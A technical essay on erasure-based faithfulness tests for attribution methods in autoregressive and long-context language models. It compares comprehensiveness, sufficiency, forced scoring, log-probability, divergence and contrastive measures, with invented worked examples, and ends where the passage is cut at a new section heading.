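# Erasure-based faithfulness tests for autoregressive and long-context language models

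## Erasure tests for classifiers, and what changes when the model writes text

An erasure test checks an explanation that scores each part of a language model's input by its importance to the output. The tester removes the highest-scoring parts, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. If the scores are right, it should change a lot. Researchers built these tests for classifiers, which read a text and return one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Many language models now write text instead, sometimes at length and from multiple documents, so the tester has to make several choices that are already fixed for a classifier.

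### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution method is any procedure that produces such scores. Gradient methods measure how fast the output probability changes as the numbers representing a word change slightly. Attention methods take their scores from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. LIME, a widely used method, runs the model on many copies of the text with random words removed, then fits a linear model to the results and uses its weights as the scores. These methods often give conflicting scores for the same model and input, as Zhao and Aletras (2023) point out in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, so someone has to decide which method to trust.

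Faithfulness is the degree to which the scores reflect what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Measuring whether explanations help people make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer.

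Training can easily produce this gap. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a sentiment classifier with an extra penalty whenever its top-layer attention departed from the words that people had highlighted. Agreement between attention and the highlights rose from 35.6 to 78.6 on a 100-point scale. For most other attribution methods applied to the same classifier, agreement with the highlights stayed about the same. The training changed the top layer, but there was little sign that the classifier relied more on the highlighted words.

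### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label $j$ on the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highest-scoring words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

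$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after the tester removes the highest-scoring words, and a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only those words, and there a smaller fall is better, which makes the name a little awkward: a low sufficiency score means that the words do suffice.

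Both numbers depend on how many words count as highest-scoring. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeat the measurement for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens (the words and word fragments in a model's input) and average the results.

In this example, a classifier reads a twenty-word review: "The first hour is slow, but the acting is superb and the ending left me happy to have seen it." The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.94, and an attribution method ranks "superb" first, followed by "happy", "acting" and "ending". This probability and those below are invented, each word counts as one token, and fractions of a word round up.

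| Share of words | Words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | superb | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 10% | superb, happy | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| 20% | the same, with acting and ending | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| 50% | the same, with six more | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.95 | −0.01 |

In a text this short, the first two shares select the same single word, so that row counts twice. Averaged over the five shares, comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is close to zero, both good results. (The ERASER formula has a sixth term and divides by six. If that term stands for removing nothing, it is zero for comprehensiveness, and the average would be 0.30.) The negative values mean that the probability of "positive" rose once "slow" was removed.

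Now suppose that removing "happy" alone lowers the probability by only 0.08. The two separate drops add up to 0.21, but removing both words lowers the probability by 0.39, because either word can partly make up for the loss of the other. A list of scores for individual words can't show this interaction. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that all such scores assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they decline to endorse.

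When DeYoung and colleagues ran the measures, the more plausible scores were not the more faithful ones on several datasets. On film reviews, where the classifier was accurate, attention matched the human highlights better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect) but had lower comprehensiveness (0.129 against 0.187, with 0.058 for random scores). On full-length reports of clinical trials, attention matched the human highlights far better than any other method, but its comprehensiveness was no better than chance. However, that classifier was poor at its task, and no method scored well there. On a fact-checking dataset, LIME scored highest on both agreement with human highlights and comprehensiveness. LIME's high comprehensiveness is somewhat weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears, because LIME derives its scores from runs with missing words and the test also removes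 words.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses two related measures for image classifiers, each based on a curve instead of five readings. The deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed from most to least important, so a good explanation gives a steep fall and a small area under the curve. The insertion curve starts from a blurred image and plots the same probability as the pixels are restored in the same order, so a good explanation gives a large area.

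### The out-of-distribution objection

A review with a tenth of its words missing is unlike the reviews in the classifier's training data. If its predicted probability falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the classifier's erratic behavior on broken text. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the same problem with images, where restoring an oval patch of a photograph on a plain grey canvas may lead the classifier to report a balloon.

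Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find the usual form of this objection too weak. They argue that, for a particular trained model, removing the words unambiguously caused the prediction to change. Asking what would have happened if the damaged text had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training data.

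Their own argument starts from people's expectation that the scores reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose somebody trains BERT, a widely used text model, to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with BERT's blank placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in the sentiment training, so the model's output on it depends largely on the random starting weights and other accidents of the set-up. Each score compares the output on the real word with this arbitrary output. The same accidents affect both the scores and the erasure test whenever the text is far from the training data.

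As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose adding damaged texts to the training data. Each training batch contained a second copy of every input with most of its words removed at random, under the same label. Accuracy on intact text fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on damaged text rose by up to 22.9 points. Comprehensiveness fell too, from 55.8 to 31.6 points for one method on a yes/no question dataset. The experiment establishes that unfamiliarity can change the scores by a large amount, but it leaves open how much of any particular score is due to unfamiliarity. The retrained classifier is a different model, and its practice in classifying texts from whatever words remain should lower comprehensiveness in any case.

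Another option is to test attributions without removing any words. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, gave a multilingual classifier the same sentences in English and in translation and checked whether matching words received similar scores. LIME, which did very well on comprehensiveness in ERASER, came near the bottom, with an average correlation of 0.04, against 0.72 for the best gradient method. The models and data differ, so the two results do not strictly conflict, but they support the observation in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that the field measures faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. The translation test measures consistency, so a method could score well while being wrong in the same way in both languages.

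Papers on newer models still raise this objection. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) raises it against full removal and builds on soft erasure, which randomly blanks out parts of each word's internal representation in proportion to the word's score. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes it in the definition of faithfulness, so that a masking test is valid only if the model was trained on masked text. Few people who test a large commercial model can retrain it, so most can meet this condition only if the model's original training already included masked text.

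### How a decoder model produces a response

BERT is an encoder model, in which each position can draw on the text before and after it. GPT-4 and Llama are decoder models. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a decoder model predicts each token from the tokens before it, which suits it to open-ended writing. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One token is then chosen, usually by sampling, and added to the input for the next step.

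The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write $C$ for the context, meaning the text supplied along with a question, $Q$ for the question and $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ for the tokens of the response $R$:

$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

Products of many small numbers are unwieldy, so testers take logarithms and add them up. The sum is the response log-probability.

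An erasure test compares a model's output before and after part of the context is removed. If the tester lets the model write again from the shortened context, the new response will have different words, perhaps only because of the randomness in sampling, and somebody must then judge whether it still means the same thing. Forced scoring avoids this by keeping the original response. The tester places it after the shortened context and measures the probability the model gives to each of its tokens. One run covers the whole response because all the tokens are known in advance.

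Suppose the context contains a sentence giving the year a bridge opened, and the model answers "It opened in 1932". With the full context, the four words have probabilities 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Without the sentence, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.05. The response log-probability falls by 3.10, from −0.89 to −3.99, so the original answer becomes about 22 times less likely. The year accounts for 2.94 of the 3.10.

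Forced scoring requires token probabilities, which a company may not provide if it offers a model only through a chat window. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts comprehensiveness and sufficiency to that case. The tester has the model write again and estimates how much of the original content remains, using a measure such as textual entailment.

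The context often comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up passages related to the user's question, adds them to the input and has the model write an answer from the combined text. The natural unit of erasure is then larger than a word. Cohen-Wang and colleagues divide the context into sources, which may be sentences, paragraphs or whole documents, and remove each as a block. They judge the resulting scores by the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score, two measures for this setting that are related to comprehensiveness. They also distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that led the model to write it, which is close to the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no source supports the statement, but the misread sentence still caused it, and only a test that removes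 text can find that cause.

### Where generated text departs from the classifier case

With a classifier, the tester tracks one number, but a 200-token response has 200 probability distributions, each over the whole vocabulary. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) treat each step as a separate classification whose input grows with each token. Adding up the log-probabilities gives a single number again, but the sum doesn't weight tokens by how much they matter to the reader. In the bridge example, the year dominated the total. In a long answer, a few important figures share the total with hundreds of articles, commas and stock phrases, whose probabilities may each shift a little when the context changes.

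The model's earlier output also becomes input for later tokens. Suppose the answer about the bridge continues with "so it was 58 years old in 1990". The tester removes the sentence with the opening date and forces the model to reproduce the original response. By the time the model reaches "58", the year 1932 is already in the response, so the probability of "58" hardly moves. The test would rate the sentence as unimportant for the bridge's age, although the age was derived from it through the first clause of the response. Walker and Ewetz make the same criticism of attribution methods that add up the prompt's direct influence on each token and ignore any influence that passes through earlier output.

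Long contexts often contain the same information more than once, especially when they are retrieved, because a search for one question tends to return several passages with the same answer. As with "superb" and "happy", removing either of two articles that both give the year may change almost nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the number of relevant sources for a statement is often small, even in a long context. But they count a source as relevant only if excluding it changes the probability of the response by a factor of two or more, so two sources that duplicate each other could both be left out of that count.

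The model may also know the answer without the context. If the bridge is the one in Sydney Harbour, the model may well have learned the year in training, so it can still answer after the tester removes every document that mentions the year. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hold that a good attribution method should credit no part of the context in that case. A tester who sees only a small fall in probability cannot tell whether the model already knew the answer or the scores picked out the wrong sources. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* reports that comprehensiveness stayed limited for every method in its test on biographies, and attributes this to models' ability to write plausible text from memory. A film-review classifier can rely on memory far less, since the opinion it has to report is in the review.

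Each removal also requires a run of the model. Hase and colleagues allowed about 1,000 passes through BERT-Base, which has roughly 110 million parameters, for a single explanation. Scoring sources by removing them one at a time takes one run per source, so one 98-sentence context in *ContextCite* would need 98 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 runs by removing random sets of sentences and fitting a linear model to the results. Their example used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which is about seventy times the size of BERT-Base and small by current standards.

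## Which output probability to track

Forced scoring gives a probability for every token of the original response, and the tester has to turn these probabilities into one number. Different ways of doing this can produce different rankings of the same sources.

Suppose a model writes a three-token response with probabilities 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Removing source A cuts the first probability to 0.09 and leaves the others unchanged. Removing source B multiplies all three by 0.4.

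| | Full context | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Second token | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Third token | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.396 |
| Whole response | 0.846 | 0.085 | 0.054 |
| Log drop, first token | | 2.30 | 0.92 |
| Log drop, whole response | | 2.30 | 2.75 |
| Log drop per token | | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Probability difference, whole response | | 0.76 | 0.79 |
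| Logit drop, whole response | | 4.09 | 4.57 |

A ranks higher than B if we track the probability of the first token, but B ranks higher if we track the probability of the whole response. Both rankings are valid because the way the response begins depends mostly on A, while B has some effect on every token.

### The first token and the whole response

Write $C'$ for the context after the tester has removed something, and $r_{<i}$ for the response tokens before position $i$. The fall in log-probability at position $i$ is

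$$d_i = \log p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_{<i}) - \log p(r_i \mid C', Q, r_{<i})$$

Tracking the first token means using $d_1$ alone. This works well when one token settles the answer, as in yes/no and multiple-choice questions, where a decoder model is most like a classifier. In open-ended writing, the first token is often "The" or "It", which reveals little about the content. The tester can skip ahead to the token where the answer begins, but the tokenizer may split "1932" into "19" and "32". The year 1923 starts with the same piece, so the probability of "19" could stay high even when the model no longer predicts the correct date.

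The fall for the whole response is the sum $d_1 + \dots + d_n$, so it includes changes that don't matter to the reader. A model can usually express the same content in many ways, but forced scoring measures only the original wording. If removing a passage makes the model more likely to write "began service" than "opened", the original response loses probability even though the content is the same. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* describes this as a weakness of LIME when it uses log-likelihoods, because a paraphrase then looks like lost evidence.

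Small changes in token log-probabilities add up over a long response. Suppose a 200-token answer contains one important figure. Removing the passage that supplies the figure cuts that token's probability from 0.90 to 0.09, a drop of 2.30 in log-probability. Another passage contributes no facts, but the answer imitates its style, and removing it makes every token 2% less likely. Each token's log-probability then falls by only 0.0202, but the total drop is 4.04, so the style passage ranks above the one with the figure. Increases and decreases don't cancel completely either. If each token's log-probability moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the total typically moves by about 1.4.

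Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, report that log-probabilities vary between repeated runs on graphics processors even when the text is identical, because the order of the arithmetic varies, which changes the rounding errors. Lower numerical precision increases this variation. They computed their scores with deterministic settings and stricter precision, which made the computation somewhat slower.

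### Dividing by length

The average drop per token is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

Dividing by $n$ does not change the ranking of sources within a single response, because it shrinks every source's total by the same factor. In the three-token example, B still scores higher, 0.92 to 0.77. The division matters when the tester averages results over many responses, because a few long ones would otherwise make up most of the total.

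Averaging over words also dilutes the effect of a removal. In the bridge example, removing the sentence with the date lowered the total log-probability of the four words "It opened in 1932" by 3.10, or 0.78 per word. If the model had added 196 words that the removal did not affect, the total drop would still be 3.10, but the average would be 0.016. The longer answer would get a lower score even though the model depends on the sentence equally in both cases.

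A different way to make responses comparable is to divide by the effect of the whole context. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* does this for a target sentence $y$. With $L(x, y)$ for the log-probability of $y$ given the prompt $x$, and $x'$ for the shortened prompt, the share that survives is

$$\frac{L(x', y) - L(\emptyset, y)}{L(x, y) - L(\emptyset, y)}$$

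where $\emptyset$ is an empty prompt. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and the study clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. In the bridge example, suppose the response log-probability is −0.89 with the full context, −3.99 without the sentence and −4.49 with no context at all. The surviving share is 0.50/3.60, or 14%, so the sentence accounts for 86% of the context's effect. Unaffected words cancel out of both halves of the fraction. The measure becomes unstable when the context has almost no effect, since the denominator is then close to zero, and the clipping hides cases where removing text makes the response more likely.

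### One selected statement

Because log-probabilities add up, the tester can restrict the sum to the tokens of one statement, from position $a$ to position $b$:

$$\sum_{i=a}^{b} d_i$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a statement as any continuous span of the response and condition its probability on the response up to that point. If the statement with the important figure takes up ten tokens of the 200-token answer, the passage with the figure still scores 2.30, but the style passage falls from 4.04 to 0.20. The passage with the figure now ranks above the style passage, as most readers would want.

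Forced scoring already returns every $d_i$, so scoring any statement in the response requires no extra runs. But someone has to choose the statement, and should do it before seeing the attribution scores, because otherwise the choice may favor one method. A statement can also score too low if earlier text in the response repeats the evidence.

### Differences, logarithms and logits

ERASER subtracts probabilities, which is reasonable for a classifier. For a generated response, the difference soon saturates. The three-token response starts at a probability of 0.846, so no removal can lower it by more than that, and removing A already lowers it by 0.76. If the effects of A and B multiply, removing both brings the probability down to 0.005. The difference then rises only to 0.84, while the log drop rises from 2.30 to 5.05. The log drop grows by 2.30 each time the probability is divided by ten,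 however small the probability already is.

A probability difference is useless for long responses. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.90, the whole response has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Every difference is smaller than that, so an average over many responses would depend almost entirely on the shortest ones.

Log probability exaggerates changes between very small probabilities. A fall from 0.0001 to 0.000001 counts for 4.61 in natural logs, twice as much as a fall from 0.90 to 0.09, even though the model was already very unlikely to write the token at 0.0001. This happens in top-k tests when the first few removals make the original answer improbable and later removals only make it more so.

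The logit, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, is unbounded in both directions, which is why Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit their linear model to it. When $p$ is near 1, the logit is much more sensitive than the log-probability. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 lowers the log-probability by only 0.009 but the logit by 2.31. This helps a tester detect evidence that several passages share, because removing one of them may slightly lower the model's confidence without changing its answer. But a fall from 0.50 to 0.09 also lowers the logit by 2.31, and a reader would notice only this second change. For long responses, $1-p$ is very close to 1, so the logit and the log-probability are practically equal.

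### The original token against a named alternative

A single token's probability reflects several decisions at once, such as its part of speech, tense and meaning. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, show this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary gradient method gives the highest score to "from", because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit equally well. The contrastive version of the method, which explains why the model wrote "barking" instead of a given alternative, highlights "dog" when the alternative is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

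Yin and Neubig call the alternative the foil. Their erasure version sets the representation of input token $x_i$ to zero and compares the effects on the target $y_t$ and the foil $y_f$:

$$S^*(x_i) = \big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big)$$

where $q$ is the model's output for a token. If $q$ is a log-probability, any influence that raises or lowers both tokens by the same factor cancels. Return to the bridge, where "1932" has a probability of 0.95 and "1923", the foil, has 0.01. Without the sentence that gives the date, these become 0.05 and 0.04, for a contrastive score of 2.94 + 1.39 = 4.33. Now suppose the prompt also asks for years in digits. Without that instruction the model might write "the early thirties", and both years become five times less likely. The plain log drop is 1.61, but the contrastive score is zero, which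 is correct if the question is why the model gave this year and not the other.

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in a single word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". Simple rules marked the word that determines which form is correct, here "teenagers". For GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and the similar GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), contrastive scores agreed with the marked words better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. For most methods the advantage grew with the distance between the marked word and the prediction, which is encouraging for long contexts. But the marked words are those a grammarian would expect the model to use, so this is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

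The result depends on the foil, the alternative output chosen for comparison. A wrong date is an obvious foil for a date, but a sentence of advice has no single alternative. Yin and Neubig warn that erasure may become intractable when the input is long and there are many foils. Longer foils also reintroduce the problem of wording, since two phrases may differ in more than the fact at issue.

### Distances between whole distributions

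The measures above use the probabilities of one or two tokens at each position. A distance uses those of the whole vocabulary. Let $P$ be the distribution at some position of the response with the full context, $P'$ the distribution with the shortened context and $M$ the average of the two. The three usual choices are

$$\text{Hellinger} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_v \left(\sqrt{P(v)} - \sqrt{P'(v)}\right)^2}$$

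$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{P'(v)}$$

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P' \,\|\, M)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The Hellinger distance lies between 0 and 1, as does JSD with base-2 logarithms. KL has no upper limit, and swapping $P$ and $P'$ changes its value.

Suppose the original token keeps a probability of 0.50 while two other tokens swap probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10. The log drop is zero, but the Hellinger distance is 0.32, KL is 0.60 bits and JSD is 0.14 bits. These three measures reflect a change in what the model might have written, which matters if the tester cares about the model's behavior over many samples but not if the question is about this particular response.

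A distance also has no sign. It grows whether a removal makes the original token less or more likely, so a passage that contradicts the answer can rank first. Its log drop would be negative.

The distances react very differently to many small changes. For the 200-token answer, assume that every token has a probability of 0.90 and a single alternative has the rest. Summed over the response, the scores are:

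| Measure | Passage with the figure | Passage with the style |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability drop | 2.30 | 4.04 |
| KL (bits) | 2.67 | 0.47 |
| JSD (bits) | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.64 | 4.09 |

For small changes, KL and JSD grow with the square of the change, so 200 tiny shifts add little to the total. The Hellinger distance grows in proportion to the change, so the same shifts add up to more, and its ceiling of 1 limits how much the decisive token can contribute. Switching from log-probabilities to Hellinger distances to escape the wording problem would therefore make it worse.

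*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses KL divergence to decide which response tokens to explain. Its method, MIRAGE, holds the original answer fixed and computes the KL divergence at each token between the distribution with all the retrieved documents and the distribution with none. Tokens whose divergence exceeds a threshold count as context-sensitive. For each of these, the foil is the token that the model would have written there without the documents. MIRAGE then uses gradients to measure how strongly the difference between the two tokens' probabilities responds to each context token, and cites the documents that contain the highest-scoring context tokens.

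This is a neat way to find a foil without asking anyone to name it. The KL step could also be useful in an erasure test. It needs only one additional run without the context, and it would filter out most of the articles and commas before the tester sums the drops in log probability. But the default threshold is the mean plus one standard deviation of the answer's own scores, so it usually selects a few tokens even if the context barely affected the answer.

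Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgments of which documents support an answer, using 1,144 examples in five languages. Agreement was 83.4% with the default threshold and 86.7% with a threshold set on 142 annotated examples. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, reached 84.2% using machine translation. These figures concern plausibility, and Qi and colleagues state that they did not aim to show which method is most faithful.

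ARC-JSD (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Attributing Response to Context*) removes one context sentence at a time, runs forced scoring on the original response and adds up the JSD over all response tokens. It then ranks the context sentences from highest total to lowest. The tokens that contributed the most were "two" in the response "A mosquito has two wings" and pieces of the founders' names in an answer about who founded a shipyard. Both examples fit the expectation that JSD plays down small changes in wording, but both are short answers that Li and colleagues chose as illustrations.

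The evaluation used four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and three question-answering datasets with contexts averaging about 5, 51 and 94 sentences. A choice counted as correct if the top sentence matched the one the dataset marks as containing the answer. On the dataset with the longest contexts, the reported average accuracy gain over earlier methods, including MIRAGE and ContextCite, was about 10.7%. As with MIRAGE, a match with a marked sentence shows that the choice is sensible, but is only indirect evidence that the model used that sentence.

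Li and colleagues prefer JSD to KL because KL becomes very large when the shortened context leaves a token with a probability near zero, which they consider common. They find total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, too coarse. It gives the same value when 5% of the probability moves among unlikely tokens as when 5% leaves the top token, and in their view only the second change damages the answer. This complaint is fair, but JSD does not fix the problem. Suppose the top token has 0.90. If an unlikely token loses its entire 0.05 to another that had none, JSD is 0.05 bits. If the top token instead drops to 0.85 and an unlikely one rises from 0.05 to 0.10, JSD is about 0.007 bits. JSD distinguishes the two cases but gives the harmless change the larger score. Their stronger argument is a direct comparison in which JSD balanced accuracy and computation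 better than the other distances.

The ARC-JSD paper also proposes reporting that the model used no evidence if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, on the grounds that the model must then have answered from memory or received irrelevant passages. But two sentences that both contain the answer would also score low, because ARC-JSD removes only one sentence at a time and the other still supplies the answer. Each score is also summed over the response's tokens without being divided by length, so a long response can exceed the threshold through noise alone.

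### Averaging over what could have stood there

Shilpika and colleagues keep the log-probability of the whole response but change what they compare it with. Instead of deleting a prompt token, they average over every token that could have occupied its position. Their attribution score for position $\mu$ of the prompt $x$ is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{p(r \mid x)}{\sum_v w(v)\, p(r \mid x_{\mu \to v})}$$

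where $x_{\mu \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ at that position and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The weight $w(v)$ is the probability of $v$ given the rest of the prompt on both sides. A decoder model supplies probabilities only from left to right, so they derive the weight from Bayes' rule:

$$w(v) \propto p(v \mid x_{<\mu}) \; p(x_{>\mu} \mid x_{<\mu}, v)$$

For each candidate token $v$, the method multiplies the probability of $v$ after the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens after $v$. It then scales the products to add up to 1.

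Suppose the response has a probability of 0.60 with the original word, which has a weight of 0.5. Two alternatives have weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and the response has probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05 with them. The weighted average is 0.34, so the score is log(0.60/0.34), or 0.57. A negative score means the response would be more likely, on average, with the replacements than with the original word. Shilpika and colleagues found a negative score in a prompt laid out as "Passage" and "Question", to which a small Llama model gave a muddled answer. The model's probabilities favored "Sentence" over "Passage", and the answer improved when they swapped the two words.

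The average includes the original word, so the score cannot exceed $-\log w$, where $w$ is that word's weight. If the surrounding text makes the word 99% certain, its score is at most 0.01, even if any other word would have made the response impossible. A score near zero can therefore mean either that the word had no influence or that its neighbors already implied it. Shilpika and colleagues distinguish these cases by the entropy of the weights, which measures how widely the weights are spread over the vocabulary. For a score near zero, low entropy indicates that the neighbors implied the word, and high entropy indicates that the word had no influence.

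The score was tested on eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, using seven prompts. Each model gave one response to each prompt under each of two ways of choosing tokens. On comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two related tests, the score beat or came close to five other methods in most cases. Seven prompts are too few to rank methods, but the definition is valuable because it specifies exactly what the token is missing from.

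### Judging a newly written response

All of these measures hold the original response fixed. The tester can instead have the model generate a new response after the erasure. If the task has correct answers, the tester can measure accuracy, although this misses changes that don't affect whether the answer is correct. For free text, an entailment model can check whether the new response still implies the original statement.

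*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies both kinds of measure to the same explanations. Each prompt gave the model short factual sentences about a person, such as "The debutyear is 1993", to turn into a biography. Each explanation method then chose the prompt sentences to explain a target sentence in the biography. The study's own method trains a network on 20,000 prompts and responses to identify which prompt and response sentences belong together, then uses that network to train a second one to choose prompt sentences. Once trained, it needs no further queries to the model it explains.

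The study reports how much of the target survives, first with only the chosen sentences (its sufficiency) and then without them (its comprehensiveness). Both are therefore scores after removal instead of falls, and a good explanation has high sufficiency, low comprehensiveness and a large gap between the two. Survival under entailment comes from an entailment model that reads the new biography. Survival under likelihood is the share of the context's effect defined above, obtained by forced scoring. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

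| How the sentences were chosen | Entailment: only them | Entailment: without them | Gap | Likelihood: only them | Likelihood: without them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study's method | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.658 | 0.534 | 0.124 |
| Matching words | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.922 | 0.197 | 0.725 |
| LIME, from rewritten responses | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.830 | 0.409 | 0.421 |
| Llama's own explanation | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 | 0.436 | 0.583 | −0.147 |
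| At random | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | 0.420 | 0.600 | −0.180 |

Word matching, which picks the prompt sentences that share words with the target, does worse than the study's method under entailment but far better under likelihood. Llama's own explanations have a positive gap under entailment and a negative one under likelihood. A tester's verdict on either approach would therefore depend on which measure they used.

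The study treats entailment as the gold standard and attributes the high likelihood scores of word matching to verbatim phrasing. That is part of the explanation, because a date or a batting average becomes improbable once the sentence containing it is removed. But this task requires the model to copy facts, so a method that finds the copied sentences may be right.

The entailment scores also have problems. An entailment model normally chooses between "entails", "contradicts" and "neutral", but the study discards "neutral". If the new biography just omits a fact, "neutral" would be the correct verdict, and the score without it could take any value. This may be why so much of the target seems to survive after the key sentences are removed. The original biographies contain errors too. In the Llama example printed in the study, the birth, debut and final years are all wrong. A rewritten biography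 with the correct year would contradict the target sentence, which would lower the explanation's score.

The two measures do agree on some things. Random choices do badly on both, and a version of LIME based on log-likelihoods had the largest entailment gap of any method on Llama, at 0.149. The study also ran the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but those results do not provide independent support because they follow the Llama results too regularly. For four of the eight methods in the entailment comparison, the Gemma scores equal the Llama scores plus exactly 0.180 with only the chosen sentences and exactly 0.060 without them. In the likelihood comparison, every Gemma score differs from its Llama counterpart by a whole number of hundredths. The study does not explain this pattern, which is a reason for caution about the Llama figures too.

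### Matching the measure to the question

| What the tester wants to know | What to track |
|---|---|
| Which source settles a yes/no or multiple-choice answer | Log-probability of the answer token |
| Which source lies behind one claim in a long answer | Log-probability of the tokens in that claim |
| Why the model gave this name or date and not another | Log-probability of the original token minus that of the foil |
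| Which sources shaped the response as a whole, including its style | Log-probability of the whole response |
| Which parts of the response depend on the context at all | KL or JSD at each token, with and without the context |
| How methods compare over responses of different lengths | Share of the context's effect that survives |
| Whether a user would receive a different answer | New responses, judged by entailment or accuracy |

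For most questions about long answers, the log-probability of a selected claim is the best default. It shows whether erasure made the claim more or less likely, does not saturate, and is not affected by wording changes elsewhere in the answer. If the claim could easily be worded differently, the tester should also have the model generate new responses. Disagreement between the two results is a reason to read those responses.

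When an API returns no probabilities, only the last row of the table remains fully available. If it returns them for tokens the model generates but not for text the tester supplies, the tester can still track the answer token and its foil for short answers. With text alone, the tester can ask the same question many times with and without a source and count how often the answer recurs. A hundred samples give a standard error of at most five percentage points, enough to detect a fall from 90% to 9% but not a change of 2%. Longer responses almost never recur word for word, so the tester has to compare meanings with an entailment model or a similarity score. The study of biographies fitted its black-box version of LIME using BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by meaning. It did not use the entailment and sentence-similarity measures for this fitting because the evaluation would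 use them, and a method has an unfair advantage when it is evaluated with the measure it was fitted to.

Counting how often new responses differ from the original broadly agreed with the fixed-response score in one study of small models. Shilpika and colleagues replaced prompt tokens with likely alternatives, had the model generate a new response, and counted exact repetitions of the original. Replacing tokens with high attribution scores changed the response most often.

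A tester could also run forced scoring on the closed model's response using an open model. Qi and colleagues decided against this for answers whose original model they could not access, because the open model would not naturally have generated them. The scores would measure what the open model depends on when it processes another model's answer.

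## How text is removed, and what removal does to position

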